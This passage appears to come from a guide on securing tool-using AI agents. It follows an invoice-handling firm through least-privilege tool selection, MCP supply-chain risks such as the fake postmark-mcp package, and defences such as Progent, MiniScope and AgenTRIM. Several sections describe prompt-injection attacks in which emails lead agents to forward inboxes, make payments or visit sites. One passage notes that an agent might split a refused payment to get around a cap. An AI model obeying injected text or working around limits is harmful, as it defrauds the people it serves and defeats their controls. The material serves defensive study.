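An agent may pick a powerful tool partly because nothing marks it as powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They wrote labels for the tool descriptions, giving each tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10, and compared five conditions: no guidance, the labels alone, a least-privilege instruction alone, both together, and a control with irrelevant labels about response times.

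They also counted high-privilege calls that ToolPrivBench's original measure leaves out. Once an agent has tried all three low-privilege tools, that measure no longer treats a high-privilege call as a violation, even though retrying any of the three would have worked. Without guidance, Kimi K2.5 committed a violation in 18.0% of scenarios but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
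|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

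*Share of scenarios in which the agent used a high-privilege tool at any point, from Parkinson and colleagues.*

For most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. Labels cut the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B switched to these tools early from 38.4% to 19.1%, but raised the share in which it switched late by 15.1 percentage points. Adding the instruction helped because it told the model to retry. With both labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without any high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

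Some of the low rates in the table need explaining. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that didn't exist, and with labels it completed far fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios without guidance because it usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That counts as a failure in the benchmark, but an accounts department might be happy with it, since a clerk can retry the €4,200 payment ten minutes later.

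Both studies used simulated tools, and an error on every first call is much harsher than normal working conditions. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, the two smaller Qwen3 models used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. The measurements can also vary a lot between set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B had a violation rate of 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second. Newer models may well do better, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Parkinson and colleagues used to draft the labels but did not test.

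Even so, the firm should withhold the ledger tool. The agent never needs it for its normal task, and a clerk can use it on the rare day when the ordinary tool is down for long. If the firm relied on an instruction instead, it would have to test the agent's choices again each time it changed models. Withholding the tool avoids this retesting, because the agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, whichever model it runs on. Labels and instructions are still worth adding for the remaining tools, since they take very little effort. Parkinson and colleagues likewise recommend using visible privilege alongside enforcement, not in place of it.

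### Showing a tool only when a step needs it

Some tasks don't need a powerful tool until a later step. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (June 2026), Iyer and Suresh Babu proposed that software should decide before every step which tools the agent can see. While reading a stranger's email, an agent would have no tool for sending or deleting mail, so text injected into the email could not get it to use one.

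Their method needs a description of each tool that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its risk level. A riskier tool also needs an authorisation, such as "payment confirmed". Before each step, the software searches for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk penalty

A low-risk tool has a penalty of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator sets *λ* according to how much risk is acceptable. At the default of 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software would choose a route of up to eight low-risk steps instead. It then shows the model only the tools for the next step, and it hides any medium- or high-risk tool until the authorisation is on record. If the authorisation is missing, the software offers a tool that can obtain it. If no tool can, it stops and asks for a person.

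Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools and 80 tasks designed to lead models to choose a risky tool. They made 240 injection attempts against each of seven models. When the software selected tools only by whether they were useful for the next step, injected text triggered a high-risk call in 25% of attempts. With the risk and authorisation checks, injected text never triggered a high-risk call, and the models still completed every task that needed an authorised tool.

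These figures are tidy because the test design largely determines them. A quarter of the tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, and a model cannot call a tool that the harness rejects. The test shows that the mechanism works as intended, but a real firm would also have to describe every tool correctly. An error in a description could expose a dangerous tool or block a necessary one.

The protection also fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation. In the benchmark, opening an email is enough to confirm its recipient, and this confirmation is assumed to rely on verified metadata. That would be too weak for the invoice agent, because a fraudster who sends a false invoice also has a real address. The firm would need a check against its supplier database before the agent could access the payment tool. Even then, the method would not stop the agent from entering the wrong amount.

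### Checking tools from outside the firm

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes third-party tools easy to connect, but it does not vet them. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the MCP specification states that the protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety. The people who build and connect the tools are responsible for both.

Checking a tool's owner means confirming that the tool comes from the company whose name it uses. In 2025 someone published a package called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public collection of software packages. It appeared to connect agents to the email service Postmark. Postmark explained in a security alert that an impostor had built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm, so a user who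 asked the company would have learned that the package was fake.

A researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* estimated that the package affected perhaps 300 organisations and stole between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. These figures are rough because they rely on assumptions about how many people who downloaded the package were using it. If the invoice firm had sent its mail through this package, the attacker would have received a copy of every message to a supplier without injecting any text.

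The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call this kind of imitation "squatting". They also warn that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions, and they recommend a standard description format without persuasive language. Parkinson and colleagues found that some models are sensitive to small changes in descriptions. Irrelevant labels about response times raised DeepSeek-v3.2's violation rate from 18.6% to 30.7%. A reviewer should therefore read the whole description that the model receives, not just the summary on a web page.

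Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. About 11.1% showed signs of a serious weakness, or roughly 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. The number of stars users gave a server had almost no correlation with its number of problems. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5%, but the second-least popular tenth had the highest, and the rate followed no steady trend in between.

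Most of the weaknesses were ordinary, especially the lack of proper authentication on servers that accepted network connections. The scanner found no instructions hidden in tool descriptions, an attack researchers have often demonstrated, but it could detect only fairly obvious wording. A firm with little time for vetting would do better to start by checking who runs a server and how it authenticates users.

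### When an approved tool changes

The fake Postmark package would probably have passed a careful review of any of its first 15 versions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls a malicious change made after approval a "rug pull" and notes that current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

Changes are common, and most are innocent. Kraishan compared the versions of 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had at least once changed the content or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In the same group, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. *MCPEvol-Bench*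 (2026) looked at the tools themselves and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%.

An innocent update can also be dangerous, as in OpenAI's example of a read-only connector that gains a write action. If the invoice firm's allow list included the supplier database connector as a whole, an update could let the agent change bank details without anyone at the firm deciding to allow it. The list should therefore name each permitted tool. A new tool, or an existing one whose input schema has changed, should stay blocked until the owner has reviewed it.

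The list should also fix each tool at a specific version. Kraishan recommends recording the server's host and a digest of the package (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), and alerting the user if either changes. Fixing the fake Postmark package at version 1.0.15 would have kept out the code that copied emails, which came in 1.0.16. Firms that had already installed 1.0.16 would have had to remove it themselves, because taking the package off npm did not remove installed copies.

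Pinning a tool to one version also blocks security fixes, so the firm has to review updates and install those that pass. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to keep third-party components up to date and regularly verify the approved versions.

A version number guarantees much less for a tool on someone else's server, because the operator can change what the tool does without changing the number. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test requests to tools on 16 servers over at least 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers even though every recorded version stayed the same. One of the seven may not have changed, though, because it reported current conditions, which naturally vary.

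The same work tested an automatic check of whether a tool still behaved like the approved one. In a simulated rug pull, the check lowered the share of calls with corrupted results from 6.3% to 1.7%. Some corrupted results still reached the agent, so a firm using such a check would also need its own reviews of the tool.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of MCP registry descriptions, found that re-examining only the tools that have changed before misses changes elsewhere. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and also checking all the servers from time to time. The invoice firm has so few connections that it can easily check them all. It should remove the web tool and any credential issued for it, instead of leaving the tool installed in case someone wants it later.

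### When the rules are too strict

A firm that chooses its tools carefully can still lose control if the approved agent is too limited to be useful. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives. For example, a clerk tired of looking up suppliers' websites might connect a personal assistant to the work mailbox. That could restore the leak paths the firm had just removed, and the firm would have no record of what the assistant did. There is little evidence on how often strict rules cause this, but it would help explain why so many enterprises have agents they don't know about.

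When the firm blocks something, OpenAI advises telling the operator which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. It also helps if requests for new tools go to a named person who answers quickly, particularly requests for harmless ones such as a table of public holidays. If clerks need suppliers' websites every day, the firm should reconsider dropping web access. It could offer a narrower tool that opens only the sites listed in its supplier database. This would add some risk, but probably less than clerks using an assistant that nobody had approved.

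## Setting and enforcing permissions

A tool on the invoice firm's allow list may still be able to do much more than the job requires. The tool for preparing payments, for example, might accept any amount for any supplier, as many times a day as the agent calls it. The firm uses permissions to limit what each tool can do, and these work only if something other than the model blocks the calls that violate them.

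### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

If the agent logs in with a clerk's account, the payment system cannot distinguish the agent's payments from the clerk's, and the firm cannot block the agent without also blocking the clerk. OpenAI therefore advises giving every agent an identity distinct from any employee's, and recording separately whom it is working for.

Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that usually stays valid until somebody replaces it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents obtain and use permission to act. They point out that anyone who holds such a key can use it, so the system that receives it cannot tell the intended agent from an attacker. They prefer to use two credentials. The first only proves which program is running. The second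 is issued when the agent needs to take a particular action, covers that action, and expires soon afterwards.

For the packaging supplier's €4,200 invoice, the harness might obtain a credential that gives read access to that supplier's contract for ten minutes. Someone who stole the credential could read only that contract, and only during those ten minutes.

Companies usually give an AI agent every credential its role might need when they set it up, and the agent holds them all during every task, as Noyan describes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons.

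Firms still need to withdraw access even when it has an expiry date. OpenAI warns that stopping a task and revoking its credentials are separate operations. A token may stay valid after a firm stops the task, and revoking the token does not stop work already under way. *CreepScope* (2026) also distinguishes checking each call from removing access after use. An agent could pass every check on its calls while still holding access it finished using hours ago.

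Many online services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise a program to act on their account without giving it their password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files or sending mail. Scopes can be very broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of token. One scope on that token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, for use on every repository the user can access. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues.

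A newer type of GitHub token can limit the assistant to reading that one repository. But the user may next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

Even the narrowest available scope may be too broad. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary scope for sending mail does not specify a recipient or a task. A firm that wants its agent to write only to known suppliers has to add that rule itself.

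### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which least privilege applies. For the invoice agent, they work as follows:

1. Tool list: the agent has a tool for preparing payments but none for releasing them.
2. Call: the agent may use a tool only at a step that needs it. While it is still opening a new email, it has no reason to prepare a payment.
3. Argument: the payment tool accepts only certain amounts and bank accounts.
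4. Returned data: a price check needs the prices and payment terms in a contract, so the contract tool can leave out the rest.
5. Delegation: if the agent passes part of its work to another agent, that agent gets only the access its part requires.

Software for building agents often covers only the first level unless the developer adds more. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that by default they limited which tools an agent had but did not check whether each call was authorised.

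The risk in delegation is easy to overlook because every credential involved can be valid. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its task was only to read, and the finance agent makes the payment with its own credential. The payment service authenticates the finance agent but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

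One remedy is to set limits on an agent's permissions before it reads anything from outside. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design for coding agents in which the harness sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available. Helper agents can receive only permissions within that maximum.

### Where to enforce a permission

Software has to enforce each permission. Surapani and colleagues compare six places where this can happen, three of which are part of the harness or directly next to it. They do not count instructions to the model as a place of enforcement, but the table includes such instructions because many firms rely on them.

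| Place | What a rule there can take into account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The whole task and conversation | The model may not follow them |
| Harness | The task, the earlier steps, the tool and its arguments | A call that takes another route avoids the check |
| Gateway, a server that all tool calls pass through | The tool, the record it affects and the details in the token | It may not know the task, or whose text prompted the call |
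| Target system | The operation and the record it affects | It often sees only who holds the credential |
| Sandbox and network limits | Files, programs and network destinations | They cannot tell whether a permitted message belongs to the task |

Checks near the model have the most information about the task but are the easiest to bypass. Checks near the affected system are much harder to bypass, but they have little information about why the agent is acting.

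Instructions protect an agent only weakly, even when they address the exact attack. AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in team chat, office work, banking and travel, and 629 versions with an attack hidden in material the agent reads. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the most effective of five attack wordings, 24.3% of attacks succeeded. Putting markers around everything the tools returned, and telling the model to ignore any instructions between them, lowered this only to 15.4%. In the banking tasks, 28.3% of attacks succeeded despite this defence.

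GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist injected text much better. But Surapani and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a model's compliance that apply to newer models too. Nobody can verify that a model will comply for every possible input, and a model that follows an instruction leaves no record that a rule was applied. They still value training models to resist injection, because it leaves fewer bad tool calls for the other checks to stop.

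The harness can block a tool call. In *Authority Is Not a String*, a small piece of added code checks each call before it runs, and if the call breaks a rule, the code stops it and sends the model the reason. This works only for calls that pass through the harness. An agent that can also run programs might contact the payment system directly, so the firm should keep the payment credential where those programs cannot read it.

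A gateway is useful when the target system lacks the necessary rule. For example, a gateway in front of the firm's mail service can restrict the agent to certain recipients if the mail service cannot. If the target system has suitable rules, OpenAI advises using them, since controls work best as close as possible to the effect they limit. A payment system that enforces a maximum amount applies it to every request, including one from a harness that an attacker has taken over.

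When an agent can run code, a sandbox covers what the other checks miss. OpenAI warns that without network limits, an agent that can run commands may bypass the controls on its tools. For instance, it could send out a file without using its mail tool. NVIDIA's promotional material for OpenShell describes a sandbox where each program can reach only the network destinations on its own list. The programs that install Python packages cannot reach GitHub's interface, and the coding agent cannot reach the public package collection. A separate rule limits which directories the agent can read or write.

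OpenAI also notes that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent. Unless a firm has set up a sandbox, it should assume that an agent running on a clerk's laptop can reach whatever the clerk's programs can.

### The invoice agent's permissions

With these pieces, the firm can write down what its agent may do. The firm has already removed web access and the tools for deleting mail, editing supplier records and releasing payments.

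| Tool | Permission | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Only the mailbox that receives invoices | Mail system |
| Send mail | Only to the address on file for the supplier whose invoice the agent is handling; no attachments | Gateway |
| Read supplier database | Only that supplier's record | Gateway |
| Fetch contract | Only that supplier's contract; returns prices and payment terms | Contract tool |
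| Read payment records | Only that supplier's payments; returns invoice numbers, amounts and dates | Payment system |
| Prepare payment | Up to €2,000 each and 20 a day; one payment per invoice number; only to the bank account on file | Payment system |
| Pass work to other agents | Not allowed | Harness |

Several rows depend on which supplier's invoice the agent is handling. The model should not be used to identify the supplier, because injected text could name a different one. Instead, the harness can look up the sender's address in the supplier database before passing the message to the model. A fraudster who forges a sender's address gains little, because the reply and the payment both use the real supplier's details on file.

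The agent still has eight possible leak paths, since the count depends on its connections and not on the rules for using them. But most of those paths can now carry only a supplier's own information back to that supplier. The mailbox is the exception because the agent can read every supplier's invoices there, and a hidden instruction from one supplier might get it to mention a competitor's prices in a reply. The firm could prevent this by letting the agent read only the message it is working on, but the agent would then miss earlier correspondence about the same bill.

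The payment caps limit the agent to preparing 20 payments a day of up to €2,000 each, or €40,000 in total. The packaging supplier's €4,200 invoice is over the €2,000 cap, so it goes to a person. If the person who releases the payments noticed nothing wrong, the most the firm could lose through this tool in a day would also be €40,000. How much the losses might grow over several days depends on how often the firm reviews the records.

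The rule of one payment per invoice number helps enforce the cap. Without it, the agent could split the €4,200 into two payments of €2,000 and one of €200. A model might do this even if no attacker told it to, because the payment system had refused the full amount and smaller payments would complete the task.

The right cap depends on the size of the firm's invoices. If most are for a few hundred euros, the agent can still do plenty of useful work under a €2,000 cap. If a third are over €2,000, clerks have to handle that third, and the firm might do better with different caps for different suppliers.

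### Permitted actions that are not part of the task

Such a table can permit an action that nobody has decided to take. In an example from OpenAI, an agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription. The payment system would receive a valid credential and a request for a permitted payment, although nobody at the firm had decided to renew the contract.

Surapani and colleagues describe the same gap in the access controls of the large cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These controls can verify that an agent may call a service, but they do not verify that a particular call belongs to the task a particular person gave the agent.

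OpenAI's answer is to limit the agent's authority to its task and to require an independent decision for any new commitment. The invoice firm could partly enforce this by having the payment system accept only payments that cite a contract covering the billed period. The renewal would fail this check because the current contract ends before the new period begins. But a second payment for the same packaging under a new invoice number would pass, since the contract would still be in force.

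Rules about single calls also miss harmful combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks that consider what the agent has already read. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, called SEAgent. It labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes, tracks how information moves between them, and can block a forbidden route or ask the user. None of the attacks in the paper's tests succeeded against it. The protection still depends on correct labels and on rules that cover the route an attacker chooses.

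### Progent: rules written for each task

The invoice firm can write its table once, but a general assistant needs different rules for each task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes these rules and ordinary software enforces them.

A Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. The software refuses any call that no rule allows. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to do what a colleague's email says:

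1. From the user's request alone, the model writes a first policy that allows only a search for that colleague's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a team chat service. The model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting there. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
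4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the injection fools the model that writes the rules, it may propose adding a tool for sending mail. That is another expansion, so it also needs approval.
5. The agent tries to send the mail anyway. No rule allows it, so the software blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent then posts the summary and finishes the task.

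The key step is distinguishing expansions of a policy from narrowings. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that a policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning the new policy allows nothing the old one refused, and an expansion otherwise. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that settles such logical questions by fixed procedures. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, even if an attacker controls what the rule-writing model reads.

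An organisation can also write permanent rules that take priority over those written for a single task. The invoice firm could forbid payments above €2,000, and no policy the model wrote for a particular invoice could override that.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten types of agent, they fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures come from a deliberately careless setting in which the software approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The first policy alone lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

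Progent lowers the attack success rate by fewer percentage points for models that already resist prompt injection. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it.

It is less clear how much Progent reduces the useful work agents do. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Betser and colleagues compared several defences and found a clear drop with Progent, but they took its results from another paper and warn that the set-ups differed. Their comparison also came out before Progent's current version of May 2026.

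*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) objected that injected text could lead Progent to loosen its own rules during a task. The approval step in Progent's current version addresses this, unless the firm approves looser rules automatically. The paper also objected that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, which is still true of an organisation's permanent rules.

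Most of the remaining successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could identify these tools without knowing in advance which to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the rules blocked every attack. Such rules suit a firm like the invoice firm, which knows its tools and can list them.

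### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

Progent relies on a model to determine which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates them from the scopes that services already publish. It sits between the agent and the user's services and starts by granting the agent no permissions.

Before the first task, MiniScope uses the services' public documentation to list the operations that each scope permits. It ranks one scope above another if the first permits every operation the second does and more. Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, for example, the scopes for reading only public events or only the user's own events permit more operations than the scope for reading events in general.

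When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. Several scopes may permit the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations, so MiniScope looks for the cheapest combination:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*), so that the chosen scopes cover every planned call

Here *x*(*v*) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Suppose a mail service has one scope with 12 reading operations, another with 3 sending operations, and a third with all 40 of the service's operations. For an agent that needs to read and send mail, MiniScope would choose the first two scopes, at a total cost of 15, instead of the third, at a cost of 40.

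The user then refuses the new scopes or allows them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope gives the agent a session token that works only through MiniScope, which checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credential if the call passes. If an email contains an instruction to delete a message and the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the plan needs a broader scope, so the user sees a request for permission to delete mail.

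Zhu and colleagues created requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and asked language models to choose the scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest sufficient set in 70–83% of cases, while two open models did so in 20–34%. Errors were more common for services with many overlapping scopes. MiniScope's calculation added 1–6% to the time a task took.

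Researchers who checked the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading mail, but it requested scopes that permitted 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail. Scopes permitting 32 operations would have been enough. A user who approved the connector would have had little reason to suspect that it had this extra access.

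MiniScope does not block harmless work as long as the plan is complete and the user grants the required permissions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was.

The evaluation measured how small the permissions were, not how many attacks they stopped. MiniScope also cannot distinguish between calls within the same scope. Once the invoice agent has permission to send email, an injected instruction could make it email anyone, so the firm would still need its own rule about recipients.

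Which scope is "smallest" also depends on how size is measured. If size is the number of operations, reading a message counts the same as deleting one, so a scope with 3 delete operations looks safer than one with 12 read operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is always a single best answer. A firm can set different weights in MiniScope, but it then has to decide how much worse deletion is than reading.

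### AgenTRIM and PAuth

Betser and colleagues' system, AgenTRIM, changes which tools an agent can use from step to step. Before deployment, it examines the agent's code and test runs to list its tools, then labels each one low or high risk. By default, tools that only read are low risk and tools that change something are high risk. During a task, the agent can use any low-risk tool freely. When it proposes a high-risk call, AgenTRIM exposes only that tool, and a second model checks whether the call fits a short summary of the task so far.

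On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgenTRIM lowered the rate of successful attacks from 24.3% to 2.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 77.1% of tasks, up from 71.1%, probably in part because the summary kept it from repeating the same call. But tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much. These rates can't be compared directly with Progent's, because GPT-4o without a defence did much worse in Progent's tests on the same benchmark.

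Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from one attack in the team chat tasks, which told the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM treated opening a page as low risk because it counts as reading, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Fetching a contract also counts as reading, but the invoice firm would want to label that tool differently. It could not label every tool high risk, though, because the agent completed far fewer tasks with that setting. The second model is also a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule, because the summary it reads draws on material an attacker may have written.

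*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a more precise kind of permission that authorises a task instead of a type of operation. For the invoice agent, PAuth would cover paying this supplier for this invoice, whereas an OAuth scope would cover preparing payments in general. The design does not require anyone to trust the agent. The paper compares the agent to an escrow company, which handles a transaction between others under terms they have set.

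*Beyond OAuth* rejects the general argument that ordinary language is too vague to produce a precise permission, but Surapani and colleagues still say that dividing a request into authorised parts can be ambiguous. For example, "Pay this month's packaging bills" does not specify whether to include a late bill from last month. They also say that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

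### Making privilege part of planning

All these systems stop an agent from using access it should not have, but they do not encourage it to choose a plan that needs less. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a way to do this, which they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees how much of the budget each option would use while it is planning. It also sees how much of the budget is going to access it no longer uses, and can give that access back.

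The price rises with the power of the access. As an example, they suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, through a multiplier:

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

Here *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has. Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to act externally. Under this rule, an agent with one of the three properties has *φ* = 1/3 and *s* = 1.5, and an agent with two has *φ* = 2/3 and *s* = 3. Adding the third would make the price infinite, so the system refuses to grant it.

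A property also stays with the agent until its session ends, because the agent may retain what it has read after losing access to the source. Once the invoice agent had read a stranger's email and a contract, it could no longer send a reply or prepare a payment in the same session. The firm would have to split the work across sessions or set a less strict ceiling.

The proposal has no test results yet, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no reason of its own to save its budget. Privilege labels on tools worked much better with an instruction to use minimal permissions, so a visible price may also need such an instruction, or training that rewards saving. The enforced limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation, because a separate component issues the credentials and withdraws them when the time or budget runs out.

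### The work of writing rules, and the work they block

Few developers seem to have made much progress in setting and enforcing permissions for their agents. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 of the 35 developers studied had controlled which data and tools their agents could access. Writing good permission rules takes time and a detailed understanding of the task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that a mistake in a rule can create a security hole or stop the agent from working, and that narrow credentials can complicate a task with many steps.

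Strict isolation can be especially disruptive. When Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each application separately, agents completed up to 34% fewer tasks, and IsolateGPT wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless cases in tasks with several tools. With SEAgent, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, so protecting an agent does not have to greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes.

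Setting permissions is harder still when a task changes midway. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two unattractive options for handling a request that a user adds. The system can clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the request alone, which is secure but loses everything the agent has learned. Or it can keep the memory and risk letting a stranger's text influence the new permissions. Progent's approval step is one way to limit that risk.

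The invoice firm has an easier job because its table has seven rows, and it can test them on last month's invoices before the agent handles any new ones. If the rules would have blocked many legitimate payments, the firm can find out why and adjust the rules. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging permission systems by wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. When a legitimate task needs more access than expected, OpenAI advises pausing it and asking for a decision, and prefers a temporary grant to a permanent one. Permanent grants could leave the agent with a little more access after every unusual invoice.

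### Agents that operate a screen or browser

The rules so far apply to agents that request defined operations with named arguments. Other agents work by looking at a screen, clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish opening an invoice from paying it. Shi and colleagues exclude such agents from Progent for now. They suggest that a future version could restrict clicks to certain areas of the screen, but this would probably break whenever a window moved or a website changed its layout.

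Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate, which enforces rules on a browser agent by checking the requests the browser sends to websites. This is better than checking the agent's clicks, because the browser has to send a request whatever the agent clicks, and the request usually shows what the click does. ceLLMate needs information from each website's developers about what the requests mean, and a firm may not be able to get this for every site its agent uses. Predicting the right rules from a task description is also still an open research problem.

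The target system's own limits work for these agents too. If the invoice firm's payment system had only a website, the firm could give the agent a login that can prepare payments up to €2,000 but not release them. The agent might still click the "release" button, but the payment system would refuse. Such limits do not help on a site that fails to check its users' rights, like the gym's booking system, so the firm should also limit which sites the browser can open.

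## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Some actions the invoice agent is permitted to take could lose the firm money it would never get back. The firm can have its payment system hold such an action until a person approves it. Each hold takes up someone's time, so the firm has to decide which actions are worth holding.

### Sorting the actions

An operator can sort an agent's actions into those that are allowed, those that need a person's approval and those that are forbidden. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For an agent that handles invoices, the operator would ask how much harm a wrong action would do, how likely the agent is to make that mistake, and whether anyone could undo it.

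The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs approval. An agent that mistakes a false invoice for a real one would probably also consider the payment routine, so it would not ask for approval.

| Action | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice or the supplier's record | Allowed | It changes nothing, and permissions already limit what the agent can read |
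| Drafting a reply | Allowed | A draft has no effect until the agent sends it |
| Telling a supplier when to expect payment | Allowed | A wrong date is easy to correct |
| Preparing a payment of up to €2,000 to an account the firm has paid before | Allowed | A clerk can cancel it before release |
| Making a first payment to a new bank account | Approval required | The account may belong to a fraudster, and the bank may not recover the money |
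| Preparing a payment over €2,000 | Forbidden | A clerk prepares it instead |
| Deleting records | Forbidden | No task needs it, and the firm might not be able to restore them |

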